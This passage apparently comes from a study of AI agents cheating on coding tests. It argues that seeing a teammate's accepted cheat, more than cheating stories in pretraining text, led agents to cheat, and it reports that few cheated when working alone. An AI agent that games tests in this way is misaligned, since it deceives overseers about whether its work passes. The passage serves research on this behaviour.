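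Pretraining on many people's text does not have the same effect as seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The models' pretraining text surely includes many accounts of programmers who cheated on tests, yet few agents cheated when working alone. The teammate's cheat was more specific, since it gave them working code for their current task and a sign that they would get away with cheating.
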